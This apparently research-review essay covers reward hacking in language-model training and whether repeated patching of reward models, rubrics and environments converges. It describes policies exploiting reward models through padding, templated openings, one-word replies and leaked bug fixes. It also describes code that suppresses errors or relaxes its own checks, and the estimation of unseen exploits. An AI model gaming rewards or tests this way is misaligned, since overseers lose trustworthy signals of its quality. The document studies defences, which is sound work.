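
About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers using natural wording and avoiding repeated or templated phrases. Without penalties, the score on that criterion fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, while scores on the other four fell by 0.12 to 0.25. With penalties, the score on the wording criterion ended at 3.66.

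The "Okay" habit shows how specific the penalties are. Without penalties, it reached about 60% of replies. With them, it grew in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered it took effect, probably the one from step 47, whose examples include "Okay, so". By then the proposer had added five other penalties, four of them against ways of making replies longer, and none had visibly slowed the habit.

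By the end of counselling training without penalties, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours that the proposer had found in the penalised run. The average reply showed more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start. With penalties, the average was below two. The starting average must have been roughly one and a half, so the penalties seem to have done more to stop these behaviours from spreading than to remove those already present.

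Exploits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In the fiction run without penalties, the share of the policy's reasoning traces that mentioned the prompts' source forum grew from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations would let the reward model detect repeated habits such as the "Okay" opening. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with access to the earlier ones. Without penalties, the MindEval score still rose and then fell. With penalties, it stayed high, and the proposer again listed stacked questions and menus of options.

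### Retraining on what the run found

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether the mined exploits could produce a better reward model, this time only for counselling. The winner of each pair was a response that triggered no penalty and had an original score above the 75th percentile, and the loser was a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. This gave about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so.

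The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one. The MindEval score of a policy trained against the new model again rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Adding penalties on top of the new reward model still helped.

So retraining did not prevent overoptimisation. Two missing measurements would help show whether it closed the exploits it targeted. The first is how often each reward model ranks the clean response first on mined pairs kept out of training. The second is how common the 20 old behaviours were in the new policy's replies. Baldo and colleagues made the second measurement for the original reward model, using a judge and a fixed set of prompts, but they don't report it for the new one.

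Test accuracy can't replace these measurements, because the test set may contain few of the exploits. If so, a reward model could score about the same whether it learned to penalise all 20 behaviours or none of them. The gain of 0.13 points does suggest that the mined pairs didn't harm ordinary judging.

The way they built the pairs may have made the patch weak. The old reward model already gave every winner a high score, so it would have ranked about seven in eight of these pairs correctly if flawed responses scored no better or worse than others. Flawed responses probably scored better, since the reward model favoured many of the flaws. But the selection did not prioritise pairs in which a flawed response outscores a clean one, which are the most useful. The filter that Srivastava and colleagues used did favour such pairs.

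The amount of data was probably not the problem. An even spread over the 20 behaviours would give 750 pairs for each, far more than the 20 to 100 that Cai and colleagues call sufficient. But some behaviours were much more common than others, so the actual spread was probably far from even. Most of the behaviours also make replies longer, so the reward model may have learned mainly to prefer short replies, which would fit the one-word replies in the second run.

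A repaired reward can still work in a fresh training run in simpler settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, then trained new policies from different random starting points. The new policies performed almost optimally in all three. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. A patch may therefore hold only for about as much optimisation as was used to find the flaws. The good results also may not carry over to language models, which have far more ways to write a reply than a controller has to set traffic lights.

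More broadly, identifying a flaw doesn't seem to be enough to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) measured five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on all three. The paper didn't test mined pairs directly.

The counselling test covers only one retraining in one domain. Nobody outside the group can repeat it exactly, because the conversations and the reward model are private. The same language model identified the flaws in both runs, so any kind of flaw it tends to miss would be underreported in both lists.

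### How new were the new exploits?

Baldo and colleagues describe the 15 behaviours found with the new reward model as mostly different from the original 20. This is true of the titles, since only "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists, but the full descriptions look much more alike. The table pairs each behaviour from the second run with the most similar one from the first.

| Found with the retrained reward model | Closest entry from the first run | Relation |
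|---|---|---|
| Explains the research behind a topic before asking about it | Lectures on why a symptom matters | Same |
| Repeats the person's words before a question (two entries) | Repeats the person's words before a question | Same |
| Reads more into the person's words than they contain | Credits the person with an insight they haven't expressed | Same |
| Asks several questions at once (two entries) | Asks several questions at once | Same |
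| Offers an interpretation before a question | Credits the person with an insight they haven't expressed | Related |
| Calls the person's observation "really useful" | Credits the person with an insight they haven't expressed | Related |
| Packs possible answers into a question | Offers a menu of directions for the conversation | Related |
| Piles up hypothetical scenarios | Wraps a question in hypotheticals | Related |
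| Prescribes a detailed plan of action | Gives long lists of detailed instructions | Related |
| Replies with a single word or fragment | None | New |
| Ends on a generic sign-off | None | New |
| Asks how an exercise felt before the person has tried it | None | New |
| Asks abstract questions full of jargon | None | New |

On this reading, six of the 15 entries are listed behaviours that came back, five are unlisted variants and four are new kinds. Another reader might classify one or two entries differently. The entries are "mostly different" only if the variants count as different. Two of the four new kinds also overlap, since "Talk soon" appears as an example of both the fragment and the sign-off.

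Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases. But the six returning behaviours suggest that retraining left some of the biases uncorrected. Better pairs might fix exploits that returned because the retraining was too weak. Where retraining worked and the policy found new exploits, better pairs for the old ones won't help, and developers need to keep searching. The experiment probably includes both cases.

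The lists give each habit one line whether it appeared in 2% of replies or 60%, so they don't show how common it was. The proposer looked for flaws in higher-scoring replies, so a returning entry is weak evidence that the new reward model still favoured the behaviour, because a few examples were enough. The proposer's instructions also mentioned stacked questions by name, which made that entry especially likely to return. The second list comes from a run with a "corrected proposal filter", which the appendix mentions without explaining the correction, so the two lists may not have followed the same rules.

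### One exploit or five?

The first list has a counting problem of its own. Five of its 20 entries describe explanations that nobody asked for:

| Step when added | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 25 | Attaches several sentences of science to a simple activity |
| 57 | Explains the clinical mechanism behind a suggested exercise |
| 102 | Lectures on why a symptom matters or what it affects |
| 162 | Explains at length why a technique works |
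| 177 | Explains why a technique works before proposing it |

These could be one exploit under five names, because the check for duplicates compares a new candidate only with penalties that are still active. The exploit entered at step 162 was one of several that soon disappeared from the policy's replies, and its penalty dropped off the list, so the check may have had nothing to compare with the candidate at step 177. The log for the fiction run does record a repeat, a penalty for excessive length that was added at step 25 and returned at step 45.

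Alternatively, the policy may have changed its behaviour to avoid each penalty. The penalty from step 25 applies to "multiple sentences" of explanation, while the examples for step 57 are short phrases such as "trains your attention". A policy that shortened its lecture to a clause would avoid the first penalty but incur the second. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports similar evasion, in which some exploits came to satisfy the wording of a patch while the underlying exploit remained.

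Existing responses could help separate these explanations. A judge could apply the step 25 penalty to the responses that prompted the step 57 penalty. If most of them trigger both penalties, the proposer renamed the same exploit, but if few do, the policy had moved to a variant.

For a developer, it is more useful to count two behaviours as one exploit if a patch for the first also removes the reward for the second. The count then depends on the kind of patch as well as on the behaviours. A written penalty covers only what its wording describes, so the five explanations may need five penalties. A reward model trained on pairs showing one kind of unrequested explanation might or might not learn to mark down the other kinds. The retraining experiment could have tested this by leaving some of the five out of the mined pairs.

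Double counting also distorts the reward because penalties add up. If all five were active and a judge found all five in one lecturing reply, that reply would lose 2.5 points instead of 0.5. Training would then strongly discourage the policy from giving explanations, even when a patient needs one.

How the entries are grouped also changes the apparent rate of discovery. If each title is counted separately, the proposer added 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and nine in the second 100, so the search seems to have hardly slowed. Merging the five entries on explanation, the two on restating the person's words, the two on hedging and the two on reassurance leaves 13 behaviours. Ten of these first appeared in the first 100 steps and three in the second, so the search appears to be running out. A coarser grouping would shrink the list further, since 14 of the 20 descriptions mention padding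 or added length. Any estimate of how many exploits remain unseen depends on which of these counts it starts from.

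## Does repeated patching converge?

Developers who keep patching a reward often stop finding new exploits, sometimes after only two or three rounds. Policies trained against the patched reward also tend to keep their quality for longer. But no study has shown that patching permanently stops the decline in quality as training continues, and in one experiment exploits kept accumulating through 100 iterations of patching. The results differ partly because researchers test different claims and partly because some rewards are easier to patch than others.

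### Three claims about convergence

An exhausted search means that one search method, with one budget, no longer finds any exploits. "No new kinds" means that exploits may still turn up, but only as repeats or variants of old ones. Stable quality means that developers can train a policy against the patched reward for as long as they like without the gold score falling.

Developers mostly care about stable quality, but it takes more resources to test than the other criteria for convergence, and it isn't guaranteed when the search stops finding exploits. The judge General-Verifier resisted every transferred string that Li and colleagues tried on MATH, yet all five policies trained against it collapsed. Quality can also hold while the search is still finding exploits. In the penalised counselling run of Baldo and colleagues, the proposer was adding penalties as late as step 177, although the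 benchmark score had barely fallen from its peak. If old exploits keep coming back, quality can fall without any new kinds appearing, as may partly have happened when the same group retrained its reward model.

Whether exploits appear to run out also depends on how hard somebody searches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked a model that scores texts for retrieval, before and after adversarial training. The smaller attack kept 8 candidate texts, tried 8 variants of each and ran for up to 128 steps, or about 8,000 attempts. The larger attack allowed about 131,000 attempts. Adversarial training seemed to help much more against the smaller attack. The random seed matters too, since a second search by Li and colleagues found thousands of strings that their first had missed.

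### A policy trained to attack the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to find exploits. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target $r_1$ and a second model $r_2$. If $r_1$ gives a response a high score and $r_2$ gives it a very low one, the response is probably bad.

They checked this assumption against a gold score. Disagreement between the two models was almost uncorrelated with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the trained attacker's responses, where disagreement was much larger. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding terrible responses but not for ranking ordinary ones.

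After rescaling both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they reward the attacker with

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt, and the constant $C$ keeps the second case below the first. They tried 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 20.5 if 0.5 is above $T(x)$. The attacker therefore gains most from responses that the second model scores very low but the target still scores above average.

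In the first tests, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold score, and two models with 8 billion parameters, which differed only in the order of their training data, learned from its labels. An attack counted as a strict success if the target model scored the response above average and the gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker met this standard on 93% of training prompts and on every test prompt. Two older attacks, which swap words for synonyms or rewrite the text in another style, never did.

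Bukharin and colleagues also tested ordinary overoptimisation by training a normal policy against the target for three times the training length that gave the best results. It succeeded on only 1% to 3% of prompts. Most of its responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. The attacker therefore finds exploits that ordinary training seldom reaches, at least in runs of that length.

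They then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. The percentages in the table come from human judgements of 50 samples per method.

| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Ordinary overoptimisation | Adv-RM | A weakness that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
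| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% | Missing punctuation |

Each model had a different weakness. Attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so a list of exploits found on one reward model may be of little use for another.

The apparent success rate also depended on the judge. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool the judges too. If so, a developer who relies on such a judge could think the search has stopped finding exploits when it hasn't.

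### Two rounds of Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues patch the target by pairing each successful attack with an ordinary response that scored above average, and labeling the attack as the worse response. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, so they stopped.

Each retraining could have introduced new weaknesses, since the two small models in the first tests had learned from the same labels and still disagreed enough for the attack to work almost every time. The attack failed anyway, which suggests that the reward model learned something broader from the pairs than how to avoid one earlier model's quirks.

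The patches also helped in ordinary training. Policies trained against the patched reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a standard one. In the tests with a gold score, Adv-RM raised peak quality only slightly, and its main effect was to reduce the decline afterwards. These results are evidence that patching extends the period of safe training, but they don't show that quality stays stable indefinitely.

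The policy was best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the attacks are too similar to one another. A third round brought little further gain. Each round also trains another attacker and another reward model, so two rounds raised the total compute from 224 GPU-hours to 672.

The main errors Adv-RM misses are those that both reward models share. Suppose padding raises a response's score by 1 with each model. With $\lambda = 10$, padding then lowers the attacker's reward by 9, so training steers the attacker away from an exploit that an ordinary policy would learn. Shared errors are probably common, since reward models often learn from similar human preferences, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found a length bias in a variety of strong models. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can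 miss responses that every model overrates. They report little exploitation of length after patching, but in the test with a gold score, the gold model's own length bias would hide some of it.

### New labels in every round

Developers can avoid depending on a second reward model by collecting new preference labels on the latest policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced the humans in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and also supplied the gold score. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. A new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against it for 6,000 steps.

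This process can correct an exploit that nobody has noticed. If the policy pads some of its answers, some new pairs will contain one padded and one unpadded answer, and the labels will record which is better. But the method can't correct a habit that has spread to every answer, because both answers in a pair will then have it. If all the counselling replies had opened with "Okay", no new pair would have contrasted that opening with another.

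Overoptimisation shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergence if each round's policy started afresh. But most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version of the method.

Part of the improvement came from having more data. Keeping all the earlier pairs worked best, and by the fourth round this gave the reward model four times as much data as in the first. Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimisation. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than those of the first round, so labels on the current policy's answers help even when the amount of data stays the same.

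The starting point for each new policy also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model may not fix a policy that has already overoptimised. Averaging the parameters of the old and new policies helped somewhat but didn't fix the worst runs.

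### Is there a point where retraining changes nothing?

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared how the scores were distributed. They rescaled the learned and gold scores to the same mean and variance and computed the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are learned scores, $b$ and $b'$ are gold scores, and $k$ is larger when two numbers are closer. The result is zero when the distributions of learned and gold scores match. In every round it first fell, as the policy came to resemble the one that had generated the reward model's training data, then rose as the policy moved further away. The rise was fastest in the first round. Each round therefore extended the region in which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still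 leave that region during training.

This measure compares the two sets of scores as a whole, not response by response, so a reward model that ranked every response backwards could get a perfect result if the scores were spread symmetrically around their mean.

Wolf and colleagues also discuss whether the loop has a point at which it would settle. A reward model with parameters $\phi^*$ is "performatively stable" if it is still the best fit to the data that results from optimising a policy against it:

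$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y,\phi)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of prompts and responses that the optimised policy produces, and $\ell$ is the training loss. Retraining such a model would return the same model. By a known theorem, repeated retraining approaches a unique stable point, with the error shrinking by a constant factor each round, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses.

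That last condition generally fails. Wolf and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.0001. At the optimum, raising one response's score by 0.001 would multiply its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the actual change is much smaller, but small changes in the reward can still lead to very different policies. A neural network's loss also isn't convex in its parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the loop converges, although it still might in practice.

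Repeated patching could converge on a reward model that still makes errors, for example if the model is too small to represent true quality. Models with 160 million parameters did consistently better than those with 70 million, so size was probably one of the limits in this experiment. Human labels would add another limit, because people make errors, while the gold model is correct by definition.

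Researchers had already studied the effect of many more rounds on ordinary language classifiers. In dynamic adversarial data collection, people write examples designed to fool the current model, researchers retrain it on them, and the cycle repeats. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) studied how robust a model would become after years of this. To get an answer sooner, it used at least 20 small rounds on a limited set of passages. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage.

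The design also had other people write examples for the same passages without a model to fool, so the effect of adversarial data could be separated from the effect of more data. The reward model studies lack this comparison; Bukharin and colleagues, for example, didn't compare their 1,000 adversarial pairs with 1,000 extra human ones. However, the design restricted the passages, which limited how many kinds of error there were to find, so even full success on them wouldn't show that the process converges on open-ended text.

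### Patching written rules

The longest run of patching comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, which built simulated environments out of regulations and similar rules. A policy reads the rules and writes a plan, and a second language model predicts the plan's outcome and scores it. Whenever a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system adds a sentence to the policy's prompt forbidding that exploit. Most runs lasted 10 iterations, but five lasted 100.

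| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with the best score | Plans that passed in the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The best scores levelled off early on average, though two of the five runs didn't peak until iterations 36 and 50. Loopholes kept accumulating to the end. The last column probably shows the share of plans that broke no patch. Its zeros don't show that the search had ended, because the column covers a single iteration in which the policy seems to have written only six plans.

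Later plans often reworded an old exploit to satisfy the patches, so the growing totals don't show that new kinds of exploit kept appearing. The airline run found 65 loopholes but matched only seven of the ten amendments on the reference list, so many of the 65 were probably variants of earlier ones.

The reward also encouraged the policy to keep looking for better outcomes. A plan that violated a patch received no reward. Any other valid plan received between 0 and 1 for its rank within its group, plus 1 if it beat the best outcome so far or 0.5 if it didn't. In ordinary training, a policy can get as much reward by repeating a high-scoring response as by finding a new one.

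The policy kept finding loopholes more likely because patched plans earn nothing, which kept forcing it to change its plan, than because of the bonus for a new record. The bonus can't explain all of them. In the airline run, the best score came at the very start, so no later plan should have received the bonus, yet the policy went on to find dozens of loopholes.

The patches are also weak because they are just sentences in a prompt. The simulator that computes the score never changes, so a reworded plan can score as well as before. Retraining a reward model, by contrast, changes the score.

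Training made the search more effective than prompting did. Across 32 environments based on real regulations, a model that saw the growing list of patches but was not trained found 43% of the loopholes that regulators later closed. With training, it found 61%. But 60 independent samples from the untrained model, with no patches, found 54%. The starting policy could therefore find most of these loopholes, which may be why adding a KL penalty made almost no difference in the three environments where the researchers tried it.

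Patched rubrics show a similar pattern over a much shorter run. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary looks for answers that a rubric scores above an honest one, and the system adds criteria to correct the scoring. When the adversary attacked the patched rubrics, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. A second round patched those. The two rounds account for all 540 cases in the run, so the figures don't show how often a third attack would have worked.

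Patching still improved the rubrics and was clearly worth doing. The honest answer came out ahead on only 33% of the tasks after repair, but that was up from 0.1% before, and the extra repair rounds raised the system's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%.

### Searching until nothing is left

Programming tasks provide the clearest case of patching that continued until a search found no more exploits. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a family of large language models, says that policies learned to find published bug fixes instead of working out their own. Xiaomi deleted leftover files and later version history from the environments and cut off network access. It then used a "hack agent" to search for remaining exploits, and the agent found many that had never appeared in training. Xiaomi repeated the clean-up and the search, finding more exploits, until the agent couldn't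 exploit any of the environments.

Even then, Xiaomi had auditors keep checking what the policy did, because it might discover shortcuts that the agent had missed. When a grader confirmed one, it set the reward to zero. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean nearly 500 exploits per step, not counting any that the auditors didn't recognise.

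A search for leaked solutions also misses some ways that code can get worse. Xiaomi found that policies trained only to pass tests increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors or relaxed its own checks. The grader that checked for exploits also ranked passing solutions by quality, and policies trained with it did this less. Xiaomi doesn't say whether the comparison used fully cleaned environments, but a hack agent looking for leaks probably wouldn't report sloppy code.

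A single round of patching can easily mislead. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, almost every patch stopped the exploit it targeted. A new search then found other exploits, and only four patches had cut the overall rate of successful exploits by more than half. Repeating the process on four better-designed benchmarks largely eliminated exploits within three iterations. But the researchers chose those four because they had done well in the first round, so the result may not carry over to the others.

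Some search loops try to compensate for the limits of their searcher. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lets the searcher read the program that checks the answers and shares each successful fix across tasks. It argues that defences against a weak but well-informed searcher should also hold against a stronger one that can't see the checking program. This argument could apply to a policy in training, which usually can't see the program either. The approach is harder to use with a reward model, because its parameters don't reveal its weaknesses the way source code can.

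The loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) stops either when the searcher fails within its budget or when the allowed number of iterations runs out. Stopping is evidence of an exhausted search only in the first case.

### Why the results differ

| Reward | Who searches | What a patch changes | Claim tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A policy trained to attack | Training pairs | Exhausted search | Reached after two rounds |
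| Adv-RM | An ordinary policy | Training pairs | Stable quality | Holds for two to three times as many steps |
| Iterated RLHF | An ordinary policy | Training pairs with new labels | Stable quality | Improves, but not reached in four rounds |
| Simulated regulations | A policy that must avoid every patch | Sentences in the prompt | Exhausted search | Not reached in 100 iterations |
| Rubrics | An adversary | Written criteria | Exhausted search | New exploits in 84% of second attacks |
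| MiMo-V2.6 | A hack agent | Files and network access | Exhausted search | Reached in all environments |

None of these experiments properly tests whether new kinds of exploit stop appearing. A proper test would sort the exploits from each round by mechanism, using the same rules every time. The retrained counselling model of Baldo and colleagues provides one such comparison, but only between two runs.

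The number of exploits explains some of the remaining differences. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who faces $N$ possible attacks, of which $k$ still work. A random search needs $N/k$ attempts on average to find the next one that works. With $N = 1{,}000$ and 20 working attacks, the first takes an average of 50 attempts and the last takes 1,000. Finding all 20 one at a time takes about 3,600 attempts, more than a quarter of which are spent on the last.

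The search is much shorter if one patch can close a whole family of attacks. Suppose the 20 attacks fall into four families of five, and finding any member leads to a patch for all five. Then the average total drops from 3,600 attempts to about 420. Cutting off network access, for example, blocks every exploit that relies on downloading a solution. A sentence that forbids one plan usually blocks much less. Training pairs are probably somewhere in between, depending on how well the reward model generalises from them.

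This model assumes that a patch never creates an exploit, which is doubtful for a reward model because retraining can change the score of any response. Suppose instead that we start with 20 exploits, and each patch closes one but creates $b$ new ones on average. If $b$ is less than 1, the expected number of patches needed to close every exploit is $20/(1-b)$, which is 40 when $b$ is 0.5 and 200 when it is 0.9. If $b$ is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite.

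Nobody has measured $b$ for a reward model. Deleting a leaked solution from a programming environment probably creates few new exploits, which would help explain why Xiaomi's search ended. Pairs that penalise padding might create more, such as high scores for replies that are too short. Developers could check this by scoring each newly found exploit with the previous reward model. If "Night." already scored well before Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, the policy had not yet found that exploit, whereas a low score would mean that the patch created it.

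## How could a developer tell that few serious exploits remain?

Developers usually stop patching when their search finds no more exploits. Bukharin and colleagues reached that point after two rounds, and Xiaomi reached it once its agent couldn't exploit any environment. But a search can come up empty either because few exploits remain or because the searcher is weak. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had two language models attack the same 49 programming tasks, where a policy earns its reward by passing tests. On 11 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. With the same instructions, the stronger Sonnet 5.5 did so on 28 or 29.

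Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to other software to find bugs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) points out that a fuzzer's guarantee covers only flaws that its inputs can trigger and the checker can recognise. An estimate of the remaining risk therefore applies only to attackers about as strong as the fuzzer or weaker. A policy in training may well be a stronger attacker than the search run before training.

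The time since the last discovery is also a poor guide. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran a fuzzer on an image library and counted the execution paths it discovered. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found its latest new path 18 minutes earlier, and after 24 hours, it had found its latest 31 seconds earlier. By a better estimate, discoveries had become about nine times rarer, although the shorter gap suggested that they were speeding up.

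### The Good-Turing estimate

That better estimate uses the kinds seen only once. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer collects 500 exploit-bearing responses from a training run and sorts them into 25 kinds, 10 of which appear only once. Take one response out and check whether its kind still appears among the other 499. For exactly 10 of the 500 responses, or 2%, it doesn't. The next exploit from the same policy is in nearly the same position, so the chance that it belongs to an unseen kind is also about 2%. With $f_1$ for the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ for the number of observations, the Good-Turing estimate is

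$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Unseen kinds can be numerous even if their combined share is small. Böhme estimates their number with a related formula, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If five of the 25 kinds appeared twice, about ten more would remain unseen, with an average share of 0.2% each.

The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts exploits into kinds. If five of the ten kinds seen once are variants of other kinds on the list, the 2% becomes 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical definition: a failure is new if the existing fixes wouldn't address it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to kinds that have appeared too rarely for a system to handle them reliably. That would suit corrupted pairs, since Omni-Judge failed on a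 mechanism that made up less than 1% of its training strings.

With 500 observations, the guaranteed precision is low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known result: with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the truth. At 95% confidence, this margin is 23 percentage points, so the developer in the illustration can rule out only an unseen share above 25%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 260,000 observations. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of kinds, and the typical error is much smaller.

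A developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop at a lucky moment. Li, Hays and colleagues solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of an unseen failure is below some level $u$. Each test multiplies the gambler's capital by

$$1 + \lambda(u - z)$$

where $z$ is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. While the true chance is at least $u$, the capital doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. A developer can therefore check after every test and stop when it does. With $u = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 1$, this takes 152 tests in a row with nothing new, but a single new kind wipes out 98% of the capital. The actual method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that early discoveries don't ruin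 it.

In an experiment on records of coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than 10% of sessions would contain an unseen kind of failure. Using a model's labels and verifying only some of them cut the number of verified labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method also doesn't account for how much damage a failure does, so it can't establish that the remaining exploits are mild.

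### How optimisation breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate describes the policy that produced the sample. Suppose the developer in the illustration patches all 25 known kinds and continues training, and that responses of the unseen kinds now earn $4\beta$ more reward than responses of the patched ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, that is a lead of 2 points, which the patch itself could have created by lowering the scores of the known kinds. If we take the sampled policy as the starting point, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of an unseen kind by $e^4$, or about 55. The unseen share of exploit-bearing responses becomes

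$$\frac{0.02\,e^{4}}{0.02\,e^{4} + 0.98} \approx 53\%$$

Training may stop well short of this optimum, and the total number of exploits may fall even as the unseen share rises. But a developer would need the unseen share to start below about 0.1%, or fewer than about one singleton per thousand observations, to keep it below 5% after this shift.

The guarantee from Li, Hays and colleagues fails for the same reason. Their proof requires that the chance of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues, which is true when the system and the mix of tasks are fixed. They can correct for a change in the mix of tasks if the developer knows how the new mix differs from the old one and the difference is bounded, but nobody knows in advance what a policy will write after more training.

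Adaptive search can make forecasts inaccurate even when the tested program stays the same. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, Böhme's method forecast that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. It covered 83.3%, because it builds new inputs from earlier successes. Most of the later forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual coverage, so moderate adaptation doesn't always make them inaccurate. However, a policy's search changes more when training updates its parameters than a fuzzer's does as it adapts.

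In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address a different gap, the one between a small test and large-scale use. An exploit that occurs in one response in 10,000 has a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 500, but a training step with 25,000 attempts would produce it two or three times. They measure the probability $p$ that each prompt elicits the behaviour and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

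Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of an unwanted output from any one prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. For harmful chemical and biological instructions, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. A developer could use the method to check whether a patched exploit is rare enough. The method can't forecast an exploit that nobody has named, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution of prompts changes. They suggest updating the forecasts continually during deployment, and a developer could also update them at each checkpoint of a training run.

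### Withholding kinds of exploit

To test whether a reward model has learned to penalize exploits beyond those on the developer's list, the developer can retrain it on pairs from every listed kind of exploit but one, then measure how often it scores responses with the withheld exploit above clean ones. The developer can compare that rate with the rates for two other reward models, one trained on no corrupted pairs and one trained on all of them.

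Suppose these error rates are 60% without corrupted pairs, 50% with every kind except the withheld one, and 5% with every kind included. Training on the other kinds then lowers the error rate by 10 points, which is 18% of the 55-point drop from training on every kind. A reward model with this result has mostly learned the specific kinds of corruption in its training data, and a developer should expect it to do badly on exploits that those kinds don't cover.

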